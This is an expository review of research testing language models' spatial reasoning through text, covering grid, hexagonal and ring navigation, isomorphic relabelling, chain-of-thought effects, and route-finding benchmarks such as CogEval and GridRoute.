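# Whether text-only language models reason about space: evidence from grid maps, connectivity tests and isomorphic relabelling

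## Testing spatial reasoning through text

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing. It writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text continues. Spatial reasoning is the ability to work out where things are, how they lie in relation to one another and how to get from one to the next. People mostly do this with the help of sight and movement. In a text-only test of spatial reasoning, the researcher describes a maze, a street plan or a room in words or typed symbols, and the model answers in words or symbols too.

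Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*. A traveller starts at a spot with an apple, moves up and finds a banana, moves right and finds an orange, moves down and finds a grape, and then moves left. What does the traveller find there?

A person can solve this question by hand by placing the apple at (0, 0), where the first number counts steps to the right and the second counts steps up. The banana is then at (0, 1), the orange at (1, 1) and the grape at (1, 0). One step left from (1, 0) leads back to (0, 0), so the answer is the apple. A quicker way is to notice that up cancels down and right cancels left, so the traveller must be back at the start. Naming the first object in the question also gives the right answer here without any spatial reasoning, but it fails when a walk returns to some place other than its starting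 point. Yamada and colleagues build their questions on such returns, which they call loop closure.

### What "text-only" describes

Researchers use text partly to study spatial reasoning separately from perception. A model that misreads a photograph of a room may get a question about the room wrong even if it reasons well about space. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) leave images out of *Grid Spatial Understanding* for this reason. A short program can also produce thousands of new text maps filled with random objects, so a model is unlikely to have met the same question in training. Yamada and colleagues took their object names from a standard list of image categories, which includes box turtles and table lamps.

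The phrase "text-only" has shifted in meaning. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) used it for models trained only on text, in their case GPT-2 and GPT-3. Many current models also process images, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds "LLMs". A text-only test today is therefore usually one where the input and output are text, regardless of what else the model can do.

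A good score is harder to interpret if the model has also trained on images. If GPT-3 uses "north" and "south" correctly, it can only have learned to do so from text, whereas a model also trained on pictures might have learned it from them. So far, training on images has not consistently helped models with written maps. Sidhu and Hockenmaier gave the same text to small language models and related image-capable models of similar size. One task was to turn a path of coordinates into directions such as "right 2, forward 1". The image-capable Pixtral scored 87% and its text counterpart Mistral 59%, but in the Qwen family the text model scored 76% and the image-capable one 44%.

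Other researchers present the same task both as images and as text. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) show image-capable models a small overhead picture of the surroundings and give language models the same view as an array of text characters.

### The dispute behind the tests

Much of the early interest in these tests came from a debate over whether meaning can be learned from text alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) traces the question to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols could mean anything to the system that handles them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict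 the islanders' messages. They argue that it could not pick out a coconut, because it has never seen one.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to one another. For example, people pay for a postage stamp and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered, and text can describe all of those relations.

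Direction words are a convenient test of spatial reasoning. As Patel and Pavlick point out, a model can learn from text that north and south are opposites without any information about which way to walk. They showed models what a few direction words meant in small grids of typed digits, then tested whether the models could work out the rest. They also rotated the grids to guard against memorised answers. The general dispute is still open. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) sets out both positions and describes the sceptical one as the more widely accepted.

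### Maps as graphs

Researchers compare maps by reducing each one to a graph, which records the places and the links between them but leaves out distances, angles and appearance. Connectivity means which places a traveller can reach from each starting point, directly or through other places. One way to write down a graph is an adjacency list, which names every pair of directly linked places.

Two maps have the same connectivity when someone can pair off their places, one to one, without disturbing any link. Call the pairing f. For every two places u and v in the first map,

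u and v are linked exactly when f(u) and f(v) are linked.

A pairing of the places on two maps is an isomorphism if it matches any two linked places with two linked places, and any two unlinked places with two unlinked ones.

The smallest maps in Yamada and colleagues' prompts provide an example. One is a 2 by 2 square grid, with four corners and moves along the sides. Another is a ring of four dots, with moves clockwise. Number the dots 0 to 3, clockwise from the top, and pair them with the corners like this:

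| Corner of the square | Dot on the ring | Move that leads clockwise to the next place |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0 | up |
| Top left | 1 | right |
| Top right | 2 | down |
| Bottom right | 3 | left |

The square has four links, one for each side, and they match the ring's links 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–0. The two diagonals of the square are not links, and neither are their partners 0–2 and 1–3. That accounts for all six pairs of places, so the square and the ring are the same graph. (Seven other pairings would do as well, since the ring can turn or flip over.)

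The same question can now be asked on either map. In the ring prompt, a traveller finds a palace at the top, a gong one step clockwise and a shopping basket two steps further on, then takes two more steps. The positions are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The ring has only four dots, so position 5 is the same as position 1, where the gong is. On the square, the same walk goes up to the gong, right and down to the basket, then left and up to the gong again.

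The ring and the square have the same connectivity but are worded differently, which changes how to keep track of position. On the ring, "clockwise" means the same thing everywhere, so a single running count is enough. On the square, one clockwise step is up, right, down or left depending on the corner, and the natural method keeps two coordinates. If a model did well on one version and badly on the other, connectivity could not explain the difference.

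A square grid and a ring have matching links only when each has four places. In a 3 by 3 grid, the central place has four links, but every dot on a ring of nine has two, so the places can't be paired with the dots in a way that preserves the links. Comparing larger squares with rings changes both the connectivity and the direction words, so either could cause a difference in scores.

Isomorphic relabelling allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps the shape of the map and changes only the names. A researcher can, for instance, rename every place or rotate all the compass directions by 90 degrees. If the renaming is consistent, the relations between directions also stay the same, so the direction now called north is still opposite the one now called south.

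### Cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the "cognitive map" in 1948 to explain how animals plan routes and find shortcuts. *Metric information in cognitive maps* distinguishes such a map from route knowledge, which lets an animal repeat the sequences of actions that connect places it knows. An animal has a map once it has combined what it learned on different routes and can use it to infer new routes and shortcuts.

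In people, this map may be more like a graph than a street plan. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let volunteers walk around a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes, then asked them to go from one object to another by the shortest route, sometimes with a barrier in the way. On successful trials, people had not walked 63% of the direct routes while exploring, or 90% of the detours around a barrier, so they had learned more than a set of routes. They also tended to choose the shorter of two paths with equally many junctions, which a graph without distances would not explain. But in an earlier study in the same maze, people who had to walk straight to a target were off by about 70 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people learn a graph with rough local distances and angles attached.

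It would be odd, then, to require a language model to represent a space accurately to scale before saying that it has a map. It is fairer to test whether the model can find new routes, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues do. They give the model a walkthrough full of detours, then ask it to find a shortcut that the walkthrough never showed.

Yamada and colleagues had another reason to expect that language models might learn something about space from text. In some experiments, people learn a spatial layout from a sequence of observations without ever seeing the whole, and a written description of a walk is such a sequence.

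### Three accounts of a correct answer

When a model answers "apple", it may have got there in at least three ways.

A language model may keep something like a map, an internal state that represents places and the links between them and that the model can use to answer new questions about them. Researchers often call this a world model.

The model may calculate with symbols, as in the hand solution with coordinates. Another such calculation is graph search, which lists the neighbours of the starting place, then their neighbours, and so on until it reaches the goal.

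A model may instead recall familiar patterns. Training text contains many tables, descriptions of city blocks and programming exercises about mazes, and Yamada and colleagues suggest that this exposure is one reason square grids might be easier for a model than hexagons. The shortcut of naming the first object would be a crude example of such recall.

These accounts lead to different expectations when the task changes.

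| Change | If the model keeps a map | If it calculates | If it recalls patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map shape | Accuracy holds for any shape the model has taken in; wrong answers tend to lie near the right place | Coordinates suit square grids and need new rules for hexagons; graph search works on any shape | Common shapes go well and rare ones badly, even with equally many places |
| Notation | Little change once the model has read the map | Best where the text already gives coordinates or links | Good only in notations common in training text |
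| Place names | Little change | Little change | Worse if the usual names were a cue |
| Meaning of direction words | Same answers, renamed | One more substitution at each step, so more slips on long routes | Answers drift back to the usual meaning |

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) expect a language model that has a spatial world model to perform consistently across equivalent descriptions of a maze. If its performance changes with the description, they take that as a sign of pattern matching.

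That second inference needs care, because a model can also fail because it misreads the notation. In a character grid, a map drawn in rows of typed symbols, each square comes a whole row later in the text than the square directly above it. The model has to work out that the two are neighbours, whereas an adjacency list makes this explicit. Most people would do badly on a maze typed as one unbroken line, but that wouldn't show that they had no sense of space.

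Consistent success is also ambiguous, because a few lines of conventional search code, given the links, would keep a perfect score through every change in the table. A gap between scores on squares and hexagons fits any of the accounts if the model learned its maps mainly from square examples. Wrong answers can help distinguish the accounts, so Yamada and colleagues measured how far the place a model wrongly named was from the correct one, both on the map and in the text of the prompt.

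The accounts also overlap. Yamada and colleagues speculate that GPT-4 may store a grid as a lookup table that links row numbers or coordinates to objects. Such a table would be a kind of map, but the model would need arithmetic to use it.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

How much a model writes before it answers can matter as much as the map. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. This helps because a language model generates each new piece of text from all the text so far, including its own. After writing "banana (0, 1)", it can use that position in later steps. A model that must answer immediately has to work through the whole walk in the computation that produces its first word.

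The wording of the prompt can have a very large effect. Li and colleagues gave Claude-Haiku-4.5 5-by-5 mazes written as adjacency lists. It solved almost none with plain instructions, but 78% when the prompt told it to look over the maze, consider different routes and check its path before answering.

Developers train reasoning models to produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so these models do it without a special prompt. They can still gain from setting out the space explicitly. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) compares reasoning in sentences with reasoning over a written grid. When Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, worked in sentences, its accuracy fell from 93% on one-step relations between objects to 27% on ten-step ones. Grids gave the best results overall and helped most clearly on long chains.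 On another set of questions, they raised the accuracy of the reasoning model Qwen3-32B by up to 8%. Anyone can inspect a written grid, but it doesn't show whether the model held a map internally before writing it down.

Differences in prompting make scores from different years hard to compare, even on similar questions. Yamada and colleagues told their models to answer "without any explanation", which ruled out a written chain of thought. Three years later, Sidhu and Hockenmaier tested navigation and gave a worked example with its full reasoning before every question.

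## Navigation on square, triangular, hexagonal and ring maps

The most detailed comparison of map shapes comes from the study that contains the apple question, which Yamada and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. It tests OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and several of Meta's Llama models, all now several generations old, so its scores are out of date. Its design still matters because later researchers reused the questions, and because some of the results depend on how the walks happen to close into loops as well as on what the models could work out.

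### How the questions work

As in the apple question, each walk is random and stops at the first place the traveller revisits, and the model has to name the object there. On an eight-step walk with object names, random guessing among the eight objects in the prompt is right one time in eight. An earlier navigation task in BIG-bench required only a yes or no on whether a route ended where it began, so random guessing would be right half the time.

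The main comparison uses four small maps. On three of them, the places are the corners of tiles, and the traveller moves along the edges. The square map has 3 by 3 places. The triangular map has three rows of tiles, and the hexagonal map has three tiles, one above the other two. The fourth map is a ring of twelve dots.

On the ring map, one instruction can move the traveller up to eleven dots, whereas each step on the other maps leads to a neighbouring place. In one prompt, the traveller starts at the top and goes 4 dots counter-clockwise, then 9, 1, 5 and 8 more the same way, then 10 clockwise, 6 counter-clockwise and 4 clockwise. On a clock face, that route goes from 12 to 8, 11, 10, 5, 9, 7 and 1, then back to 5, where the traveller had earlier found a safety pin. The eight steps of a ring question are therefore eight additions or subtractions on a clock.

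### Scores by shape

Yamada and colleagues collected 6,100 answers from GPT-4 on maps of different shapes and sizes, with routes of different lengths. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each feature of a question changes the odds of a right answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. With p for the chance of a right answer, n for the number of steps and m for the number of links on the map, their result is

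ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3.448 + s − 0.345n − 0.002m

The value of s is 0 for a square grid, −1.820 for a triangular one, −2.117 for a ring and −2.327 for a hexagonal grid.

For a square map and eight steps, leaving out the small links term, the right-hand side is 3.448 − 2.760 = 0.688, so p = 1 / (1 + e^−0.688), or about 0.67. For a hexagonal map, it is 0.688 − 2.327 = −1.639, and p drops to about 0.16. Each extra step multiplies the odds by about 0.71, so switching from a square to a hexagonal map lowers the odds as much as adding nearly seven steps to the route.

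The number of links made no significant difference. For example, in the main comparison, the 3 by 3 square and the ring of twelve both have twelve links, yet GPT-4 scored 0.69 on the square and 0.22 on the ring.

| Shape | Places | Links | GPT-4, estimate from the regression | GPT-4, measured | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 9 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Triangle | 10 | 18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
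| Ring | 12 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Hexagon | 13 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

All of these figures are for eight steps. The regression's predictions are close to the measured scores except on hexagons, where GPT-4 did much worse than predicted and worse than random guessing. Llama2-70B and CodeLlama-34B followed the same pattern with lower scores. GPT-3.5 fell below chance on every shape, and the two smallest Llama models got almost nothing right.

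### People on the same questions

For the human scores, Yamada and colleagues recruited 23 people through the online platform Prolific and gave each 30 minutes to answer 14 questions. Four were easy checks on very small maps. The researchers dropped the five people who got more than one check wrong, which left 18 people and 180 answers.

People outperformed GPT-4 on every map shape, by the widest margin on the ring, where clock arithmetic, an everyday skill, applies. People also had difficulty with the triangular and hexagonal maps. Yamada and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely encounter such maps and ordinary language describes them poorly.

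Each shape had only 41 to 48 human answers, so the human accuracy figures could be off by roughly 9 to 15 percentage points either way. The checks also included small triangular and hexagonal maps, so excluding people who failed them may have removed those who struggled with these shapes. When the researchers excluded only the one person who failed the square check, human accuracy was 0.48 on triangles and 0.36 on hexagons, still far above GPT-4's.

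The conditions were unequal, though. People had about two minutes for each question, and the published procedure includes no rule against sketching or taking notes. GPT-4 had to name the object straight away.

### Whole maps, family trees and rectangles

In the walks described so far, the prompt describes each place only when the traveller gets there. Yamada and colleagues call this the local setting. In their global setting, the prompt first lists every object on the map and then gives a route. One 3 by 3 map has a soup bowl, a mongoose and a ski in its second row, and a stopwatch, a bow and a wolf spider in its third. The traveller starts at the soup bowl, goes down, right, right and up, and ends at the ski.

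GPT-4 did somewhat better in the local setting than in the global setting, which gives it the complete map, on both squares and rings. A likely reason is that the local prompt names each object right after the move that leads to it, while in the global prompt the model has to work out that "down" means three objects further on in the list. The order of the list also affects the score, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers wrote the map.

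Yamada and colleagues also tested a family tree whose nine members were again random objects. One question might ask for the cousins of a moped. To find them, the model has to go up from the moped to its parent and grandparent, then down through the parent's sibling to that sibling's children. An answer counts as correct only if it names every cousin. For comparison, the researchers used squares and rings with nine places and routes of four steps, all in the global setting. GPT-4 did best on the square, then the tree (0.51), then the ring. GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models did better on the tree than on the square.

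The tree has no loops, so only one route joins any two members. Its questions also use words such as "cousin" and "grandparent", which are common in ordinary writing. Either feature may have made the tree easier for the smaller models, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, the square was not the easiest structure for every model.

In another test, the model read a description of a walk that covered every place in a rectangular map and had to give the map's height and width. One way to do this is to track the column and row at each step. The width is then the rightmost column minus the leftmost, plus one, and the height is calculated the same way from the rows.

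GPT-4 got 61% right on 3 by 4 rectangles but only 10% on 2 by 6 rectangles, which have the same number of places. Among rectangles with 24 places, it scored 16% on 4 by 6, about 2% on 3 by 8 and 0.5% on 2 by 12. Long sides may be hard because they require counting further. GPT-4 would also get these scores if it estimated the number of places and then named the most compact rectangle with that many places.

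Removing the object names generally lowered accuracy, although the names have no bearing on the grid's size. Orientation also affected accuracy, in a way that neither account predicts. GPT-4 did better on 4 by 3 grids than on 3 by 4 grids with object names, but did better on 3 by 4 grids without them. The other models could not do the task at all.

### Patterns in the wrong answers

When GPT-4 was wrong, it nearly always named an object from somewhere else on the map. Yamada and colleagues measured how far each wrong answer was from the right one in two ways, and compared both distances with those of random picks. The spatial distance is the smallest number of moves between the two objects on the map. The temporal distance is how many objects apart they are in the text of the prompt.

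For example, a 3 by 3 map might have A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle and G, H and I at the bottom. The walk goes A, B, C, F, I, H, E and then back to B, so the correct answer is B. If the model answers C or E, it is off by one move on the map, but in the text C comes one object after B and E comes five after.

On square maps in the local setting, GPT-4's wrong answers were more often one move from the correct object on the map, and more often one object from it in the text, than random picks from the same walks. This is only modest evidence that GPT-4 represented the map's layout, because consecutive objects on a walk are always neighbours on the map, so a model that was off by one line in the text would produce both patterns. Among the wrong answers one move away, GPT-4 also tended to choose objects close to the correct one in the text.

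The global setting better separates distance on the map from distance in the text. If a prompt lists a 3 by 3 map row by row, the place directly below another comes three objects later, and the place two rows below comes six objects later. A model that treated the map as a plain list should make fewer errors at greater distances in the text. GPT-4's errors instead peaked at distances of 3 and 6 and were spread almost equally along rows and columns.

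These peaks are good evidence that GPT-4 used both dimensions of the square, but they don't show that it had a map in any richer sense. A model that updates a row number and a column number but misses one "down" will also end up exactly one row away, which is three objects in the list.

On hexagonal maps, by contrast, errors peaked at a distance of 2, both on the map and in the text. Yamada and colleagues found that GPT-4 was often naming the first object of the walk.

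On a hexagonal map, a trip round one tile takes six moves, and the next larger loop, round two tiles, takes ten. So if a walk first returns to an earlier point on its eighth move, without simply stepping back, it must have spent two moves reaching a loop and six going round it. The right answer is then always the third object, as in both of the paper's eight-step examples, so answering with the first object is two places off.

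On the eight-step hexagon questions, a model that always named the third object would be right nearly every time without tracking the route, while one that always named the first would do worse than random guessing. GPT-4's hexagon score of 0.05 therefore reflects a consistent bias toward the wrong object as well as a failure to follow the route.

On a map with a single hexagon, the same habit would give the right answer every time, because a full loop always ends where it started. That may be why hexagons had a value as high as 0.16 in the regression, which pooled maps of different sizes.

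If the places on a square map are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so after eight moves the traveller is on the starting colour again. The answer can therefore only be the first, third, fifth or seventh object. Anyone who noticed this could guess right one time in four, but GPT-4's accuracy of 0.69 is far above that too. The same reasoning doesn't work on triangular maps, because a loop there can take three moves.

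If the answer is the seventh object, the traveller has just taken one step back, so a model can answer by undoing the last move. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes a small navigation model that handles these back-and-forth questions with a separate mechanism in its early layers, while loops of 4 to 12 moves depend on later layers. A loop-closure score that mixes the two kinds of question can overstate how well a model handles real loops.

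On triangular maps, GPT-4's wrong answers were about as far from the right place as random picks. But they clustered one object away from the right answer in the text, and in 42% of those one-object errors GPT-4 had named the starting object.

### Why squares were easier

Familiarity may be one reason. Yamada and colleagues compare GPT-4 to people who grow up in cities with regular street plans and may find older, irregular cities harder to navigate.

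Yamada and colleagues also turned the square grid by 45 degrees, so that its links ran diagonally. GPT-4 scored 0.66 on it, against 0.71 on the upright grid in that experiment. A tilted grid must be much rarer in ordinary text than an upright one, so familiarity with upright tables can't be the whole explanation, and they conclude that having two axes also helps. The high score also makes it unlikely that diagonal moves alone caused the lower scores on the other maps. But OpenAI has not described GPT-4's training data in enough detail to check how many hexagonal maps it contained.

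Squares may also be easy because they suit coordinates. Hexagonal grids need a more complicated system. *Exploration of Infinite Triangular and Hexagonal Grids by Synchronous Robots without Chirality* (2026), a paper about simple robots searching endless grids, labels each place on a triangular grid with two whole numbers, but on a hexagonal grid it adds a third, 0 or 1, to distinguish two kinds of corner. When the hexagons have a point at the top, as in Yamada and colleagues' prompts, the links from one kind of corner lead up, down-left and down-right, while those from the other lead down, up-left and up-right.

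Following a given route does not require that third number. A model could treat the hexagonal map as a square grid, where "up" adds one row and "up-right" adds one row and one column. A trip round a hexagon uses each of the six directions once, and opposite directions cancel, so the row and column numbers return to their starting values. Each corner has a different pair of numbers. This method answers all the hexagonal questions correctly.

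The same method fails on triangles. Going right, then up-left, then down-left traces a triangle back to the start, but on squared paper it ends one column to the left of the start. Counting each sideways move as two columns corrects this. If coordinates were the main obstacle, GPT-4 should have done worse on triangles than on hexagons. It did better, scoring 0.20 on triangles and 0.05 on hexagons, but the two scores are hard to compare because GPT-4 tends to name the first object.

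GPT-4 might also have misunderstood the description of the map. The original prompt for hexagons describes a "pointy-topped regular hexagonal tile map", a phrase many readers would find confusing. Yamada and colleagues wrote longer versions that explained how the tiles fit together and how many directions lead from each corner. Accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.09 on hexagons and from 0.20 to 0.24 on triangles, gains they regard as within the margin of error. The longer text also contradicts itself, calling the angle at the top "pointed or acute" and then giving every angle as 120 degrees. Even so, accuracy with the clearer descriptions remained far below accuracy on squares.

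That experiment changed how the prompt explained the map but kept the direction words, which may also matter. A single hexagon could test this because it is the same graph as a ring of six dots, just as the 2 by 2 square is the same graph as a ring of four. A full clockwise trip from the top corner of the hexagon is down-right, down, down-left, up-left, up and up-right, while on the ring it is "one step clockwise" six times.

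The main comparison can't settle this, because it compares three hexagons with a ring of twelve dots and allows long jumps on the ring. Yamada and colleagues note that these jumps in effect link every dot to every other. A fair version would move one dot at a time. It would also need to list the six objects first and then move the traveller back and forth, because a plain loop would always end at the first object.

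#### Letting the model write or draw

The rule against explanations could have hidden an ability to solve the questions step by step. Yamada and colleagues ran a few small trials without it. Worked examples helped GPT-3.5 on a ring of three dots, but the gains levelled off at about three examples. The team also had CodeLlama-34B write a short program that traced the route on a 3 by 3 square. Its code often moved the traveller to the wrong place, so it scored lower with a program (0.20) than without one (0.25).

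Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) ran a much fuller test in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*. They gave the navigation questions to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can also read images, and compared three ways of answering: at once, after reasoning step by step in words, or after writing a short program to draw the route and looking at the resulting picture. The scores are percentages.

| Shape | Answer at once | Steps in words | Drawing |
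|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Square turned by 45 degrees | 63 | 51 | 52 |
| Triangle | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Ring | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 8 | 61 |

When GPT-4o answered immediately, it scored almost the same as GPT-4, so whatever it had learned from images did not help it with hexagonal maps described in text.

Written steps raised GPT-4o's score on upright squares from 68% to 98%, so the ban on explanations probably accounts for most of GPT-4's mistakes there. They helped far less on the other shapes and lowered the score on the tilted square. The gap between squares and hexagons grew from 65 points to 90. This is consistent with GPT-4o being able to write out a reliable calculation for upright rows and columns but not for other directions. It would have got nearly all the hexagonal questions right if it had applied the squared-paper method correctly, so it either used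 another method or made mistakes in applying this one.

With drawings, the scores were much more even across shapes, and the hexagon went from the worst result to the best. This was no longer a text-only test, since GPT-4o looked at a picture, and the drawing software kept track of the pen's position for the model. The result still shows that GPT-4o could usually turn the description of a hexagonal route into correct instructions, so it understood the words well enough but had difficulty keeping track of where the route led.

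Drawing the map made upright square grids harder for GPT-4o to navigate, perhaps because it misread some of its own pictures. When Menon and colleagues used the same method to have the model recognise digits made of typed characters, they found that misreading was the main source of error.

### Other shapes since 2024

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of square, triangular, ring and hexagonal maps on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The low hexagon scores therefore apply to GPT-4 and GPT-4o and don't establish a limit for language models in general. These questions require only short sums for a model that writes out its reasoning.

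Strategy games for language models have since used hexagonal maps. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), models command opposing forces on a map of 15 by 15 hexagons. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), low-cost models compete for cities and villages on an island of 11 by 11 hexagons. Because the pieces in such games stand on the tiles rather than the corners, each position has up to six neighbours instead of three.

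*Beyond Scaling* also gives its models a coordinate system and rules for finding neighbouring tiles, which removes much of the difficulty that Yamada and colleagues wanted to measure. Neither work runs its game on a square map for comparison. A model may lose because it misjudged the map or, equally, because it chose a poor strategy.

Broad collections of tests don't help much either. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 23 tasks that cover spatial reasoning among other skills. Google's Gemma 4 31B leads LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard with 0.744, but that figure is for the whole collection, so the model's spatial score could be either strong or weak.

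*Grid-Bench* (2026) takes a more similar approach, although it varies the number of dimensions rather than the shape of the cells. It gives a model the starting contents of a grid with two, three or four dimensions, a set of rules and a list of events, all as text. The model must then write out the complete final grid. A program carries out the same events, so the researchers can check every cell. The six models tested got far fewer grids completely right as the lists grew longer, and models that did about equally well on single events had very different scores on long lists. Some models still got many of the changed cells right after a long list, even when the full grid was wrong.

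## Route finding and judging what is connected

Yamada and colleagues gave the model a route and asked where it led. Finding a route instead requires working out how places connect across the whole map. On the small map below, # is a wall, a dot is open floor, and a traveller has to get from S to G by moving up, down, left or right.

```
S  .  #  G  .
.  .  #  .  .
.  #  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

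In the bottom row, the second square and the last square each have two open neighbours. A wall on the second square would cut the map in two and leave no route from S to G, while a wall on the last would leave the rest of the map connected. Because the neighbour counts are the same, telling the two squares apart requires checking the whole map for another route. Connectivity is a global property because a change to one square can decide whether two distant places are connected.

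### Breadth-first search

Breadth-first search is a standard way to find a shortest route. The start gets a 0, every open square next to it gets a 1, every unnumbered open square next to a 1 gets a 2, and so on. The left grid shows the numbers for moves in four directions, and the right grid shows them when diagonal moves count too.

```
0  1  #  9 10        0  1  #  4  4
1  2  #  8  9        1  1  #  3  4
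2  #  6  7  8        2  #  2  3  4
3  4  5  6  7        3  3  3  3  4
```

With moves in four directions, G is nine moves from S, although it is only three columns away. Stepping repeatedly from G to a neighbour whose number is one lower traces the route back to S. The route is as short as possible because the search numbers every square at one distance before moving to the next. If a round adds no new squares and G still has no number, there is no route. If the second square of the bottom row is a wall, the search stops after numbering six squares, all on the left.

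Diagonal moves turn the map from a four-neighbour grid into an eight-neighbour grid, in which a square away from the edge has up to eight open neighbours. The shortest route now takes four moves. It runs diagonally down from S to the third row, then up to G, passing between two walls that touch only at a corner. If the rules forbid passing between such walls, the shortest route goes along the bottom row and takes six moves. The extra wall would block that longer route but not the shorter one, so whether S and G are connected at all can depend on this rule. If the prompt doesn't state the rule, a model's answer may be marked wrong only because the model assumed a different one.

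### Rooms, friendships and invented links

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test of route finding in eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and the first version of Anthropic's Claude. The tasks came from experiments in which people had watched videos or sequences of images, so the text versions were new.

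CogEval uses six graphs. Some are simple lines or trees, and others are made up of clusters with many links inside each and few between them. It presents the same graphs as rooms, social ties or relations between objects. A friendship network has links but no compass directions or distances, so the social questions test connectivity without geometry.

In one room prompt, the lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, which contains $50. The model has to choose the room that leads to the most money, which is room 2. A follow-up then says that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The correct answer becomes room 1, and the model has to combine the new links with the old ones to work it out. The room numbers hint at the first answer, because odd rooms lie on one path and even rooms on the other,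 but this hint is misleading after the change.

GPT-4 scored 0.99 on average when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It did much worse on the clustered graphs. Asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed all 30 times at the least random setting, and its success rate never rose above 10% at more random settings. It gave routes that were too long or looped, and over 20% of its four-step plans used links that did not exist. But it did well when the researchers asked it to list the linked pairs.

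The models did worse on a tree of seven places than on parallel lines with twelve, so size alone does not explain these failures. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the simpler prompts spell out entire routes, which a model can copy with small changes. The clustered prompts give only single links, so the model has to join them into a route itself.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. In Momennejad and colleagues' regression, the odds of a right answer were 1.78 times as high when the prompt described a graph as social ties as when it described rooms numbered in order. For places without an order, the odds were 0.29 times those for numbered rooms. Both effects varied with the graph and the task, so they don't show that models generally do better with friendships than with rooms. Adding a plain description of breadth-first search to the prompt helped somewhat with routes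 inside a cluster, but hardly at all with routes to the next cluster.

CogEval has no human scores for the same text, and its models predate reasoning models, so it is mainly of historical interest. Its contrast between listing links and using them resembles a later result in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026). That paper found that models store relationships from a prompt mainly as separate pairs and combine them when a question requires it, although its prompts stated only two relationships at a time.

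### Routes around obstacles

CogEval's places have names and doors. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *GridRoute*, instead tested models on open floors with a few square obstacles:

- 10 by 10 cells, with two obstacles of 3 by 3
- 20 by 20 cells, with three obstacles of 4 by 4
- 30 by 30 cells, with four obstacles of 5 by 5

The prompt lists the obstacles as coordinates, and the model must return a path from start to goal as a list of coordinates, moving in four directions. The distance between the start and goal is at least 30% of the map's diagonal.

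These maps test getting round an obstacle more than judging connectivity. Even laid end to end, the obstacles are too short to cut a map from one side to the other, so at most they close off a pocket. The researchers also used breadth-first search to make sure that every question had a route. Their prompts included an instruction to return an empty list if no route existed, but that was never the right answer. Obstacles cover 18% of the smallest map but only 11% of the largest, so a drop in scores on larger maps is more likely to come from longer routes than from denser obstacles.

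The researchers compared prompts that gave plain instructions, a list of steps to follow or two solved examples with prompts that described a search method. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before backing up, so the first route it finds may be long. Dijkstra's algorithm always continues from the unfinished square nearest the start, which is effectively breadth-first search on a grid where all moves are the same length. A* also uses an estimate of the distance left to the goal.

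The table gives the percentage of routes that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle, on maps with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells.

| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 48, 26, 11 | 76, 61, 62 | 69, 57, 54 |
| Steps to follow | 73, 68, 53 | 84, 75, 69 | 70, 60, 62 |
| Two solved examples | 85, 70, 67 | 62, 68, 67 | 70, 56, 56 |
| Depth-first search | 79, 67, 72 | 3, 1, 1 | 61, 54, 57 |
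| A* | 80, 74, 66 | 65, 48, 41 | 82, 74, 70 |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 81, 69, 73 | 78, 66, 50 | 67, 52, 63 |

No prompt was best for every model. Describing an algorithm in the prompt helped DeepSeek-V3 a great deal on the largest maps, but often made GPT-4 Turbo worse. With the depth-first prompt, GPT-4 Turbo almost never gave a continuous route from start to goal.

Li, Tao and colleagues sorted the failures into five types: steps of the wrong length, paths through obstacles, paths off the map, empty answers, and routes with the wrong start or end. Larger models made fewer steps of the wrong length and mixed up the endpoints less often, and their remaining errors were mostly paths through obstacles. With plain instructions on the largest maps, every answer from Llama was a continuous route between the right endpoints, but only 54% were valid. The model could take steps of the right length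 towards the goal without checking them against the obstacles.

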